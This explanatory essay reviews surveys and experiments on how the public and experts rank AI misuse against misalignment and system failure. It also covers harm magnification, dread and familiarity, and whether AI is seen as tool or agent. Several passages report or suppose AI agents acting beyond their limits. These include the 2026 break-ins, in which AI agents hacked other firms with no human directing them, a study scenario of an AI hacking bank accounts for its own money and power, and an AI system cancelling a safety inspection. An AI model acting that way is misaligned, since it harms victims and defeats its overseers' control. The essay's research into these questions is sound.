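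The lead for weapons and cyberattacks is modest. If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5 percent of the panel would have chosen each risk. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, but nearly three-quarters of the panel left the category out. The category is also broad, ranging from a country's autonomous weapons program to a single hacker with a commercial chatbot, while several other kinds of misuse had categories of their own.

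Careless use, which covers overreliance and unsafe use, ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks came readily to mind, or may have cared about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. Ease of recall could also explain the concern about weapons and cyberattacks, but the specialists gave those risks high ratings too.

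Experts on the panel disagreed sharply about misalignment. One expected that by 2030 leading AI models would complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks and so be capable of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another thought AI tools were not yet advanced enough to form their own goals. A third argued that any harm would come from human values built into the model. Part of their disagreement was about what counts as misalignment, since a system can do something its developers never wanted whether or not it has its own goals. The panel answered in autumn 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents provided real cases to argue about.

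### Who should act, and how much it would help

People who fear misuse most may still hold developers more responsible than users for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and experts agreed particularly strongly about malicious use and the safety of AI systems. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high on most risks. Users and the public generally scored much lower. The "users" category includes both criminals and ordinary customers, so a low score doesn't mean that the experts excused criminals.

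One panelist disagreed, at least about discrimination, and compared AI to a knife. If the law held knife makers responsible for stabbings, they would sell only blunt knives, and a determined attacker would use a club. The analogy works better for a general skill, such as writing persuasively, than for detailed help with a biological weapon, because a developer can try to block that help without making the rest of the system useless.

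Many researchers in the London survey worried about how people would use AI, which O'Donovan and colleagues interpret as a sign that they see the technology itself as neutral. Yet two-thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects.

The Delphi panel also expected safeguards to reduce both dangers. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 9 percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and by 8 for misalignment. Each drop is a little under half of the original risk, so the estimates give no obvious reason to prioritize either danger. They also can't show where money would do the most good, because the researchers didn't ask what any particular measure would cost or whether it would work. The researchers add that a risk with a high starting estimate has more room to fall.

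### Local officials

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues asked 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022, and another 504 in 2023, what effects they expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050. Eighty-three percent expected more surveillance, the most common of the fears the researchers highlight, followed by misinformation at 69 percent and weaker data security at 64 percent. Fifty-nine percent expected more political polarization, and 53 percent saw a threat to American democracy. Nearly half expected AI to reduce jobs in their community, while 17 percent expected it to create them.

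The list resembles the public's, and much of it concerns what people do with AI, but it doesn't rank misuse above system failure. Surveillance is deliberate, yet an official who installs cameras to find stolen cars probably doesn't consider that misuse. Data security is also ambiguous, as privacy was in the Annenberg survey. None of the main results concerns AI acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it.

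Eighty percent of the officials thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial, and 72 percent said the same of rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Rules aimed largely at system failure thus had nearly as much support as rules to protect data.

These answers are several years old, and opinions were already changing quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. From the first survey to the second, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent. About half of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so public debate may have shaped their expectations more than experience of governing it.

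### How much depends on who is asked

Elites and the public agree most clearly about misinformation and cybercrime, which rank high in nearly every group. They also tend to rank deliberate harm above misalignment, although the gap is small among the risk specialists, and we can't tell from the local officials' answers whether they do the same.

Researchers and the public differ more on everyday errors. In the Civiqs poll, errors and misinformation together were the top concern, at 21 percent. Only 4 percent of the researchers in London's survey named performance as their greatest worry, and adding misinformation brings the total to at most 12.8 percent. Researchers may take errors for granted or expect to fix them, while people outside the field who get a wrong answer don't have that confidence. The wording of the two questions may also explain part of the difference. Jobs come first in some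 polls of the public, but only 7.1 percent of researchers named them.

The choice of experts also affects the results. O'Donovan and colleagues invited anyone who had recently published on AI, including people who study its social effects or apply it in other sciences. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk, and 46 percent of their panel claimed expertise in misalignment. People who choose to work on a danger are likely to take it seriously. The Delphi researchers acknowledge this, and note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a proven forecasting record do.

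How researchers ask the question may matter just as much. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and doesn't let them describe the risks in their own way. They asked an open question instead, which avoids both problems but doesn't produce probabilities.

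The London survey and the Delphi study show little about the views of the people building the most advanced systems. More than three-quarters of the London sample worked at universities or research organizations. Of the Delphi panelists who named their type of employer, only nine (4 percent) worked at a leading AI company, and 12 worked for a government.

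## Why intended harm seems larger than accidental harm

Surveys and expert panels record which danger people fear more, but rarely why. One possible reason is *harm magnification*, the tendency to judge the same damage as larger when someone caused it on purpose. Suppose a hospital cancels a patient's operation because its computers are down. If the patient hears that hackers did it, she gets angry and wants them punished, and the lost day seems worse than if a technician had unplugged the wrong cable. On this account, people who detect intent want to blame someone, and that desire raises their estimate of the damage.

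### The chief executive and the river

Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske described how intended harm seems larger than accidental harm in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that it was a mistake, and others that he did it on purpose to make employees work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount either way. Moyer (2013) reports in *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* that people who read the deliberate version rated the harm 39 percent larger on a scale from 0 to 100.

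That result alone doesn't prove an error. Employees whose boss has cheated them lose trust as well as pay, and may reasonably expect him to do it again. A reader could count that as extra harm.

In another experiment, 55 people read about a town with a water shortage, then saw its losses in quick succession, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and estimated the total. The correct answer was $2,862. Those who thought the shortage was unintentional gave an average of $2,753, about 4 percent too low. Those who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose gave an average of $5,120, which is 79 percent too high.

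Accounts of the unintentional version differ. Moyer describes a man who diverted the river by accident, but *Intent to Harm*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, describes a drought. If it was a drought, only the intentional version had a human culprit, and that difference, rather than intent, could explain part of the gap. The first experiment avoids this problem because the same executive caused the loss in both versions.

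Ames and Fiske also tested whether people gave higher estimates for intended harm because they were careless or were including a penalty in the total. The difference remained when they paid participants for accuracy, and when participants entered the sum of the losses and any punitive damages separately. Courts often ask jurors to make this separation, so the result suggests that jurors may struggle to do it.

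### From blame to a larger estimate

In some of the experiments, Ames and Fiske also measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish the person responsible. They used mediation analysis, which tests whether a third factor can statistically account for the link between two others. The desire to blame fully accounted for the link between intent and the size of the estimate. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a summary of their seven studies, notes that they couldn't run this test on the drought because nobody was responsible for the lack of rain.

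Mediation analysis doesn't show whether the desire to punish came before the judgment that the damage was large. People might have wanted more punishment because they already thought the damage was enormous, and the figures could look much the same.

The original studies also relied on people's own reports of wanting to blame. A follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (Ames and Fiske, 2015), borrowed methods from animal research, which infers how much an animal wants something from what it chooses and how hard it works. People who had read about deliberate harm chose to blame, condemn and punish over other appealing tasks more often than those who had read about unintentional harm. A second experiment also measured motivation by people's effort, speed and persistence in blaming. This is better evidence that intent makes people want to blame, but it doesn't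 show how much of the inflated estimate of harm comes from that desire.

People are also biased when they judge intent. In *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent*, Staples and Plaks (2024) had 1,451 people read about killings. When the killer's intent was ambiguous, participants judged members of stigmatized racial or political groups more harshly. The study didn't test AI, but something similar could happen there. A person who distrusts AI companies might blame a chatbot's dangerous advice on deliberate greed, while someone who trusts them might see a mistake.

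No one appears to have published an exact repeat of the river experiment, but several studies with other materials found the same pattern. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the researchers had matched the range of harms. The judges and attorneys rated intentional harm about the same as the others did but rated accidental harm lower, so the gap between their ratings was, if anything, wider.

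Good intentions can also make harm seem smaller. In an experiment in *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, the average rating of harm was 4.49 when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 in a control condition and 2.32 when the person had good ones. Neither of these studies gave participants costs to add up, so they support the direction of the effect but can't show who misjudged the damage.

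### Blame when an AI system is involved

None of these experiments was about AI. Only a few studies vary intent in harm involving AI, and they ask who is to blame or responsible, not how much damage was done. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, come closest. They divided about 160 British and American participants among three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version the user tells it to. In another the user asks only for money, and the AI chooses hacking as the means. In the last, the AI decides by itself to seek money and power. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100:

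| Who chose the hacking | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 87 | 47 |
| The AI, to meet the user's goal | 50 | 74 |
| The AI, to meet its own goal | 49 | 73 |

Misuse by a person drew the strongest blame. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack banks. Blame for the human averaged about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. If blame inflates estimates of damage, people should judge the same theft as larger when a criminal planned it than when an AI did. This prediction combines two separate lines of research, and nobody seems to have tested it.

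The prediction is weaker when people can also blame the developer. Carro and Lagnado added a company that had either ignored a failed safety test or never run one, and participants judged it a major cause of the theft in both cases. In three experiments in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022), people blamed an AI system more when they perceived the harm as intentional, but they blamed the developers most. A system failure can therefore also give people a human to blame, which may make the harm seem larger in the same way.

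*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a survey with two cases of widespread harm. In one, a person uses AI to run a deliberate misinformation campaign, and in the other, a person innocently shares false AI advice during a public health emergency. Participants are asked to rank who is responsible, not to estimate the damage. A direct test would show people the same list of losses from a bank theft and vary whether a criminal, an AI agent or a software bug caused them.

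It is also uncertain how far harm magnification explains the polls. Participants in the experiments read about damage that had already happened, and each saw only one version, whereas Quinnipiac asked people to compare two possible dangers. In the 47-country study, where people rated each danger separately, concern about manipulation and harmful use exceeded concern about system failure by only 2 points. The share of people who are concerned doesn't measure how much damage they expect, but such a small gap doesn't suggest an effect as strong as the one in the river experiment.

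### Fear after an attack

People can add up past losses correctly and still be more afraid of what a deliberate attacker will do next. William Burns and Paul Slovic studied this fear in the 2010 chapter *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*. Their scenarios described a disaster at a local theme park and varied whether it was terrorism, whether it involved an explosion or an infectious disease, and who the victims were. They also varied the motive, whether negligence or suicide was involved, and whether 0, 15 or 495 people were killed or injured.

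Rosoff and John (2009), in *Risk Perception*, report that 121 business students in California each read 16 scenarios. Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human Rights*, reproduces some of the questions. For example, students rated from 1 to 9 how much at risk they would feel after learning of the event, and said which public places they would avoid.

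Students' answers depended most on whether the event was terrorism and on the mechanism, such as anthrax or a bomb. Whether the event involved negligence or suicide, the motive, and the type of victim mattered less, and the number of casualties made little difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Students felt more at risk after terrorism than after other events, and more at risk from anthrax than from a bomb. Terrorists were responsible for both the anthrax and the bomb, so the difference between those two can't come from intent. It may reflect dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable and catastrophic.

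The result for casualties is weaker than it sounds. Each student read about both terrorist and other events, but saw only one casualty figure throughout. A student who reads about 15 casualties may already give a rating of 8 out of 9, which leaves little room for a student who reads about 495 to go higher. The difference might have been larger if each student had seen both numbers. The experiment, which Slovic calls a pilot study, also had only about 40 students for each number, so it could have missed a modest effect.

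Comparing terrorism with the other events doesn't isolate the effect of intent, because the other events included deliberate crimes as well as accidents. A terrorist group's claim of responsibility also suggests that the attackers are organized and that more attacks may follow. The separate factor for motive doesn't isolate intent either, because for terrorism it compared attackers who wanted prisoners released with attackers who wanted to spread fear.

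Rosoff and John describe another study, of 1,000 people across the United States, whose results make the students' answers less surprising. For both terrorism and other events, perceived risk was more closely related to how likely people thought an event was than to how many deaths they expected. Perceived risk was most closely related to the event's potential for disaster. People may care about scale but consider the number of casualties in one event a poor guide to what could happen next.

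### A simulation of how fear spreads

In *The Diffusion of Fear*, Burns and Slovic (2008) used the survey results to build a computer model of a city with 1 million adults. In the model, an event at a theme park exposes 1,000 people and kills 500. Investigators respond, television covers the investigation, and people perceive more risk. Residents move from normal to "concerned" and then to "fearful" as they watch the news and talk to each other. Officials, doctors and community groups then reassure them, and people move back from fearful to concerned.

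Each event has a "risk signal", a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it suggests further danger. Burns and Slovic chose these numbers from the survey and from conversations with emergency workers, and they also chose how long each investigation would take:

| Event | Risk signal | Investigation (days) | Fearful after two months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1.0 | 60 | 44 |
| Bomb attack | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
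| Accidental propane explosion | 0.3 | 10 | 20 |

The researchers built the assumption that casualties matter little into the simulation, so its results don't independently confirm it. In the formula for how quickly the investigation grows, the risk signal has a weight of 0.85, casualties 0.10 and public fear 0.05. Investigation also has a weight of 0.85 in the formula for television coverage, so the risk signal affects coverage too. With other weights, the number of deaths could matter much more.

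Burns and Slovic conclude that terrorism causes considerably more fear than the accident, which is true when fear peaks. After two months, however, the bomb is only 4 points ahead of the propane explosion, while the bomb and the anthrax attack are 20 points apart. They attribute that larger gap mainly to the longer anthrax investigation. In the model, a long wait for answers therefore prolongs fear more than malicious intent does. How quickly help arrives matters even more. If reassurance takes one day on average, 20 percent of people are fearful two months after the anthrax attack, but if it takes five days, 62 percent are.

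The 44 percent matches a national survey taken two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which 21 percent of people were very afraid and 23 percent somewhat afraid. Burns and Slovic warn that the survey and the model may not measure fear in the same way. *Public Response* (Burns, 2009) compares how long the effects of several real shocks took to fade by half. The drop in London rail travel after the 2005 bombings took about 45 days, the drop in American air travel after September 11 about 90 days, and investors' fear during the 2008 financial crisis about 65 days. The financial crisis was not an attack, so slow recovery isn't unique to deliberate harm.

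### Bias or useful information

The river experiment is the best evidence that harm magnification is a bias. Participants saw the losses on the screen, and the sum didn't depend on why the water had disappeared. Ames and Fiske argue that such errors matter because money spent on preventing one harm can't be spent on preventing another. They suggest that governments sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with malnutrition or global warming. Their experiments offer a possible reason for this, but didn't measure any government's spending.

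Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) argues that vivid images of a terrorist attack draw attention to how terrible another would be and away from how unlikely it is, an effect researchers call probability neglect. But the essay also notes that terrorism really differs from other disasters in that somebody intends the harm and no one can announce that the danger is over.

The main reply, based on those differences, is that intent helps predict what will happen next. In-Mind's *CEO's, morality, and minds* gives the example of a knife thrower who nicks an assistant. The cut is the same either way, but after an accident tomorrow's show is about as safe as any other, while after a deliberate cut the assistant should reconsider going back on stage.

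An adversary can repeat an attack that worked, change tactics when a defense stops it, and look for the weakest point. Suppose a power station has two independent safeguards, and each is out of order one day in a thousand. Both will be out of order on the same day by chance about once in 2,700 years. An attacker who learns how to disable both can choose the day, so the station's long record without an accident offers little reassurance about an attack. Phillips and Pohl make a similar objection to articles that compare the odds of dying in a terrorist attack with those of being crushed by furniture. They note that, to many people, those odds don't capture the difference between the two. One difference is that terrorists, unlike furniture, can adapt to precautions.

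The chance that an attacker will succeed again justifies more fear of the next event, in proportion to that chance, but not a higher estimate of the harm the last one caused. In an invented example, a software fault and an attack each cost $1 million. After repairs, the fault has a 10 percent chance of recurring once, and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of succeeding once more. The expected totals are $1.1 million and $1.6 million, so the attack deserves about 45 percent more concern. If the police arrest the attacker and nobody takes over, most of that difference disappears. Intent can also make a danger easier to reduce, because the threat of punishment deters some criminals but doesn't prevent software faults.

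People can also easily count the same information twice. Someone who has already raised their estimate of the probability of an attack because criminals keep trying shouldn't become more afraid because the criminals are malicious, unless the malice also makes the damage worse.

For AI, the reply gives a good reason to worry more about misuse than a system's ordinary error rate would suggest. A chatbot may refuse nearly every dangerous request in testing, but a criminal can keep rephrasing one until it works and then share the wording with others. Accidents can also repeat, even with no adversary. A popular chatbot may give the same bad advice about chest pain to thousands of users before anyone notices.

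The reply that criminals adapt gives much less reason to fear misuse more than misalignment, because an AI agent pursuing a goal can also try another route when something blocks it. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other firms had no criminal directing them. Anyone who fears criminals because they adapt has a similar reason to fear such agents, to the extent that the agents can keep adapting after their developers respond.

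## How familiar incidents and dread shape the ranking

Intent is only one of the qualities that make a danger frightening. A hazard that could kill thousands of people at once may scare the public more than one that kills as many one at a time, even if nobody means any harm. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues began to measure such qualities, partly to learn why ordinary people and experts judge the same technologies so differently. Researchers call their method the psychometric approach.

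### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a psychometric study, people rate hazards on several scales. *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers* describes nine characteristics that such studies measure: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how soon the harm follows, whether it strikes one person at a time or many at once, how severe it is, how much people dread the risk, how new the risk is, how well the people exposed to it understand it, and how well scientists understand it.

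Researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that rise and fall together. If the hazards that people consider uncontrollable are usually also the ones they consider fatal and catastrophic, a single score can replace all three ratings without losing much information. The analysis usually produces two such scores. The first, *dread*, combines those three qualities. The second, unfamiliarity, often called "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. A bicycle would score low on both. *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Governance in Decommissioning* attributes public fear of nuclear power to dread and unfamiliarity, because an accident could be catastrophic and people can't see radiation or know for years whether it has harmed them.

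Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to seven digital hazards. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate each hazard from 1 to 7. These are the average scores for four of them:

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
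| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was the least familiar of the seven hazards, and the workers dreaded it slightly more than phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money). Yet they rated phishing much riskier. Workers who dreaded generative AI more also tended to rate it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unfamiliar they found it made almost no difference to their ratings.

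Comparing phishing with generative AI isn't quite fair, because phishing is a crime, while Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI as a technology that produces text, images and video, and gave ChatGPT as an example. Someone may consider ChatGPT fairly safe and still fear what criminals do with it.

No study seems to have rated AI scams, chatbot errors and loss of control separately on dread and unfamiliarity, so the comparisons here are rough guesses. An AI scam resembles phishing, which is familiar and moderately dreaded. An ordinary chatbot error is also familiar but less dreaded, because it rarely kills anyone and the user can often check the answer. Bad advice about chest pain would score higher on dread.

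Loss of control should score near the top on both dread and unfamiliarity. It is uncontrollable by definition, it could kill everyone, and even experts disagree about whether it can happen. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes even AI in general as high in novelty and low in perceived control.

The two scores don't always describe a hazard well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined American perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the hazards. The same could happen with loss of control over AI, and a dread score that averages control with fatality might then hide the quality that matters most.

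### Why loss of control doesn't come first

Only a third of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about autonomous agents than about humans using AI to do harm, though more people should fear loss of control than misuse if dread drives fear. The other respondents may consider loss of control less likely, harder to picture, or further off.

A German survey offers the most detailed evidence about likelihood. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people about 71 statements on what AI will do in ten years. Each person rated 15 statements, so about 230 people rated each one. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 (will not happen, or low risk) to +100 (will happen, or high risk):

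| In ten years | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | +67.7 | +68.4 |
| AI determines warfare | +23.8 | +66.4 |
| AI administers justice | −28.7 | +64.6 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | +18.1 | +57.2 |
| AI writes news independently | +55.5 | +50.3 |
| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | +42.3 |
| AI drives cars independently | +68.9 | +36.1 |

People rated criminal misuse as the riskiest of all 71 developments. Loss of control came eighth, 11 points behind on risk but almost 50 points behind on likelihood. Many people therefore seem to think losing control of AI would be nearly as dangerous as criminal misuse but much less likely.

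The fear of criminals using AI doesn't seem to come only from ignorance of the technology. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts as well as the public. The experts generally saw less risk in AI than the public did, but the two groups evaluated criminal use similarly.

Perceived likelihood can't fully explain the ranking, because it had no significant relationship with perceived risk across the 71 statements. People considered self-driving cars the most likely development but only moderately risky, and AI judges unlikely but very risky. This could be the same *probability neglect* that may inflate fear of terrorism. However, people may have rated how dangerous each development would be if it happened, which is a reasonable reading of the question.

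People rated AI destroying humanity as less risky than AI writing news on its own. Hardly anyone can think that automated news is worse than extinction, so many people probably rated extinction lower because they didn't expect it. Probability neglect would also make the ranking harder to explain, because people who ignored likelihood completely should have rated nothing as riskier than extinction.

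Loss of control may also be harder to picture than misuse, and so may seem less likely. People tend to judge events as likelier when examples come to mind easily, a tendency called *availability*. Someone whose aunt lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam can recall the case in detail, and may overestimate how common such scams are.

But people can easily imagine machines out of control. The Minnesota truck driver who worried about jobs also mentioned *The Terminator*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative agents and minds more vivid, though it calls for more research on whether this happens. However, people have no real case of lost control to remember, since viewers know that the film is fiction. If people consider misuse more likely because they can recall it happening, then availability and likelihood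 are partly the same explanation.

The evidence about timing is weaker. The German survey can't separate timing from likelihood, because every statement was about the next ten years. A person who expected humans to lose control of AI in 2050 would have had to rate that as unlikely. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how AI experts and registered American voters rated 18 large-scale scenarios. Voters' ratings linked AI cyberattacks and a collapse of reliable information with economic damage. The researchers interpret this as greater concern about more immediate risks, but the link doesn't show how much the expected date affected anyone's fear. Researchers could test the effect of timing by giving people the same scenario with different dates.

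The voters' answers also suggest that misuse may be just as dreadful as loss of control. Their estimates of the likelihood of misuse were linked to their estimates for geopolitical risks, which were in turn linked to those for catastrophes. Some of the people who told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm "humanity" may have been thinking of a war or an engineered disease. Both are as catastrophic as many loss-of-control scenarios, and people already know that hostile governments and terrorists exist. The German ratings fit this explanation, since AI in warfare was almost as frightening as criminal misuse. If people had been choosing between scams and extinction, their greater concern about misuse would be much more puzzling.

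### What people notice and what they hear about

Experience with AI makes some problems much easier to recall than others. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans, mostly in August 2025. Participants imagined using a chatbot. Half read only about an everyday situation, such as looking for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and described what could go wrong. The other half also read about a specific failure, such as the chatbot recommending a cereal that contains nuts, and rated how likely a similar failure was in real life.

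When participants had to think of a problem themselves, they mostly described bad answers. About 28 percent of responses mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27 percent mentioned hallucinations (false information presented as fact). Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or problems that arise before a chatbot reaches its users, such as developers' misuse of personal data. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they can see in a chatbot's answers but miss those that come from how a company built or released it.

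When participants read about a specific problem, however, they generally considered problems in how people use AI the most likely. These included malicious use, such as a newspaper writer using Waso to invent a fatal train accident, but also careless and dishonest use. Everyone who read about students having Waso write their essays thought this very likely, while only one person who read about Waso giving a gibberish summary of an article thought that very likely. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, and cheating on an essay is very different from a cyberattack.

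Polls show a similar difference. People often mention errors when the question is open-ended, but misuse ranks higher when the poll lists the dangers. The study's results suggest that people are aware of misuse and consider it likely, but don't think of it first when they imagine using a chatbot themselves. Its design probably strengthened that pattern because, as the researchers acknowledge, people who imagine themselves as the user are less likely to think of the user as the source of harm. The participants were also unusually experienced, since 93 percent already used generative AI.

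Li and colleagues suggest that people may have considered misuse likely because they had heard about it in the news, but they didn't measure what news anyone followed. The explanation is plausible because deliberate harm is easier to report than accidental failure. A journalist covering a deepfake scam can interview the victim, pursue the culprit and play the recording. If a faulty program wrongly rejects a loan application, the applicant may never learn that AI was involved, and the bank may not know that the program made a mistake.

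Researchers call the wider process the *social amplification of risk*. News reports, official warnings and conversations can make the public's response to an event much larger, or smaller, than its direct harm would suggest. Burns and Slovic's simulated city models this process, with television and conversation spreading fear after an attack. One voice-cloning scam might lead to a local news report, then a warning from a bank, then worried discussions in thousands of families that never received such a call. An AI's wrong answer about a recipe probably wouldn't be discussed outside the household.

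News coverage also makes the idea of losing control of AI familiar. Brauner and colleagues summarize several studies of AI in the media. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed three decades of coverage in *The New York Times* and found that it was more positive than negative, but that concern about losing control of AI had grown. Pablo Sanguinetti and Bella Palomo compared newspaper headlines from before and after the release of ChatGPT and found that newspapers often presented AI as an opaque, autonomous force beyond human control, and that coverage became more frequent and more negative after the release. Experts can amplify this fear too. Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman argue that awareness of existential risk may come more from experts' public statements than from actual incidents.

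These results count against the theory that people fear misuse more simply because they read more about it. They don't settle the matter, because they don't show how often newspapers covered scams compared with chatbot errors or runaway AI. A story that describes AI as uncontrollable can also be about criminals. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) finds a lack of systematic research on how people come to see even AI built for specific tasks as risky.

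The media studies also predate the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Those break-ins gave reporters cases of misalignment that involved victims and named companies, which had already made scams easy to report.

### Whether fear of extinction displaces other fears

Some critics of the AI safety field argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. If they are right, more coverage of loss of control should make people less worried about scams, bias and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, who read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The participants were American and British, according to DIZH, a digitalization initiative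 of Zurich's universities.

People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about current harms. This shows that news can increase fear of the more speculative danger, as social amplification would predict. It also suggests that fearing one AI danger more doesn't make people fear others less, which fits Clearer Thinking's finding that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others.

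The experiments don't compare misuse with system failure, because the immediate harms they covered included discrimination and job loss, which often involve no malice. They also don't show that fear of extinction leaves people's *ranking* of dangers unchanged. Suppose someone rates their concern about misuse at 4 out of 5 and about loss of control at 3. If a headline raises the second rating to 5, they are as worried about misuse as before, but they would now pick loss of control if they had to choose between the two. Enough such headlines could reverse the result of a poll like Quinnipiac's even if nobody became less worried about misuse.

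Priorities matter for governments too, because they have to choose which problems to deal with first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly supports strong regulation of AI but ranks AI low compared with other issues.

Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. That caution is appropriate, because even if readers can easily worry about two dangers at once, a regulator can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly accepts the experiments as evidence that such discussion doesn't simply distract individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make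 documented harms less visible.

### Whether vivid descriptions increase concern

Clearer Thinking's study offers some evidence against the idea that people fear a danger more when they can easily picture it. Participants who read long descriptions with examples, which should make a danger easier to picture, were only 0.14 points more concerned, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those who read one-sentence definitions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

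The long descriptions were vivid. The one for scams included criminals who clone a child's voice to get money from a parent. The one for superintelligence described a scenario in which a billion AI systems, each smarter than any human, work together toward the same goal and could end all life on Earth.

Travis M. suggests several reasons the descriptions made so little difference. Participants may already have had settled views, since 74 percent said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI. They may already have been too worried for more information to add much, although the median concern of 2.63 left room for an increase. Their concern may also have depended as much on their values as on facts.

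This result weakens the idea that loss of control ranks low only because people can't picture it, but doesn't rule it out. People in the long-description group read more about all 16 concerns, so if the extra detail had made every danger more frightening by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same. A better test would give some people a long description of superintelligence and a short definition of scams, and give others the reverse.

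The short definitions were already fairly vivid. The one for scams included "faking the voice of someone you know," so the longer version had less to add. With about 200 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

The long descriptions contained many real examples, but participants read them in one sitting. They did not follow a real event for weeks, with news of more victims, arrests and official warnings. Travis M. thinks concern might rise if hypothetical dangers came true and people learned about them from the news. Hoes and Gilardi found that even headlines could increase concern about catastrophe. The two studies' findings differ on how easily information changes people's fears, possibly because Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments could detect smaller changes.

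## Whether people see AI as a tool or as an agent

People's fears about AI may also depend on whether they see it as a tool or as an agent. Someone who sees it as a tool, like a hammer or a spreadsheet, will look for the danger in whoever is using it, while someone who sees it as an agent, which chooses its own means or even its own goals, will look for the danger in the system. Suppose a company tells an AI system to cut costs, and the system cancels a safety inspection. The first person would blame the manager for a careless instruction, while the second would say the system made a bad choice and might have made it under a more careful manager too.

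People blame AI more when it seems to choose for itself. When the AI in Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories chose the crime itself, participants blamed it more than they blamed the user, and in one experiment a fifth of their explanations mentioned its autonomy. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes four experiments on how people react to AI that seems autonomous or able to feel. People saw AI as more harmful when it seemed autonomous, but their support for policies to govern it didn't increase.

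Most people seem to see AI as something between a tool and an agent. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews research on how much of a mind people see in machines, and concludes that people consider machines more able to plan and act than to feel. In an early survey, people ranked a social robot's ability to plan and act between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but its ability to feel near a dead person's.

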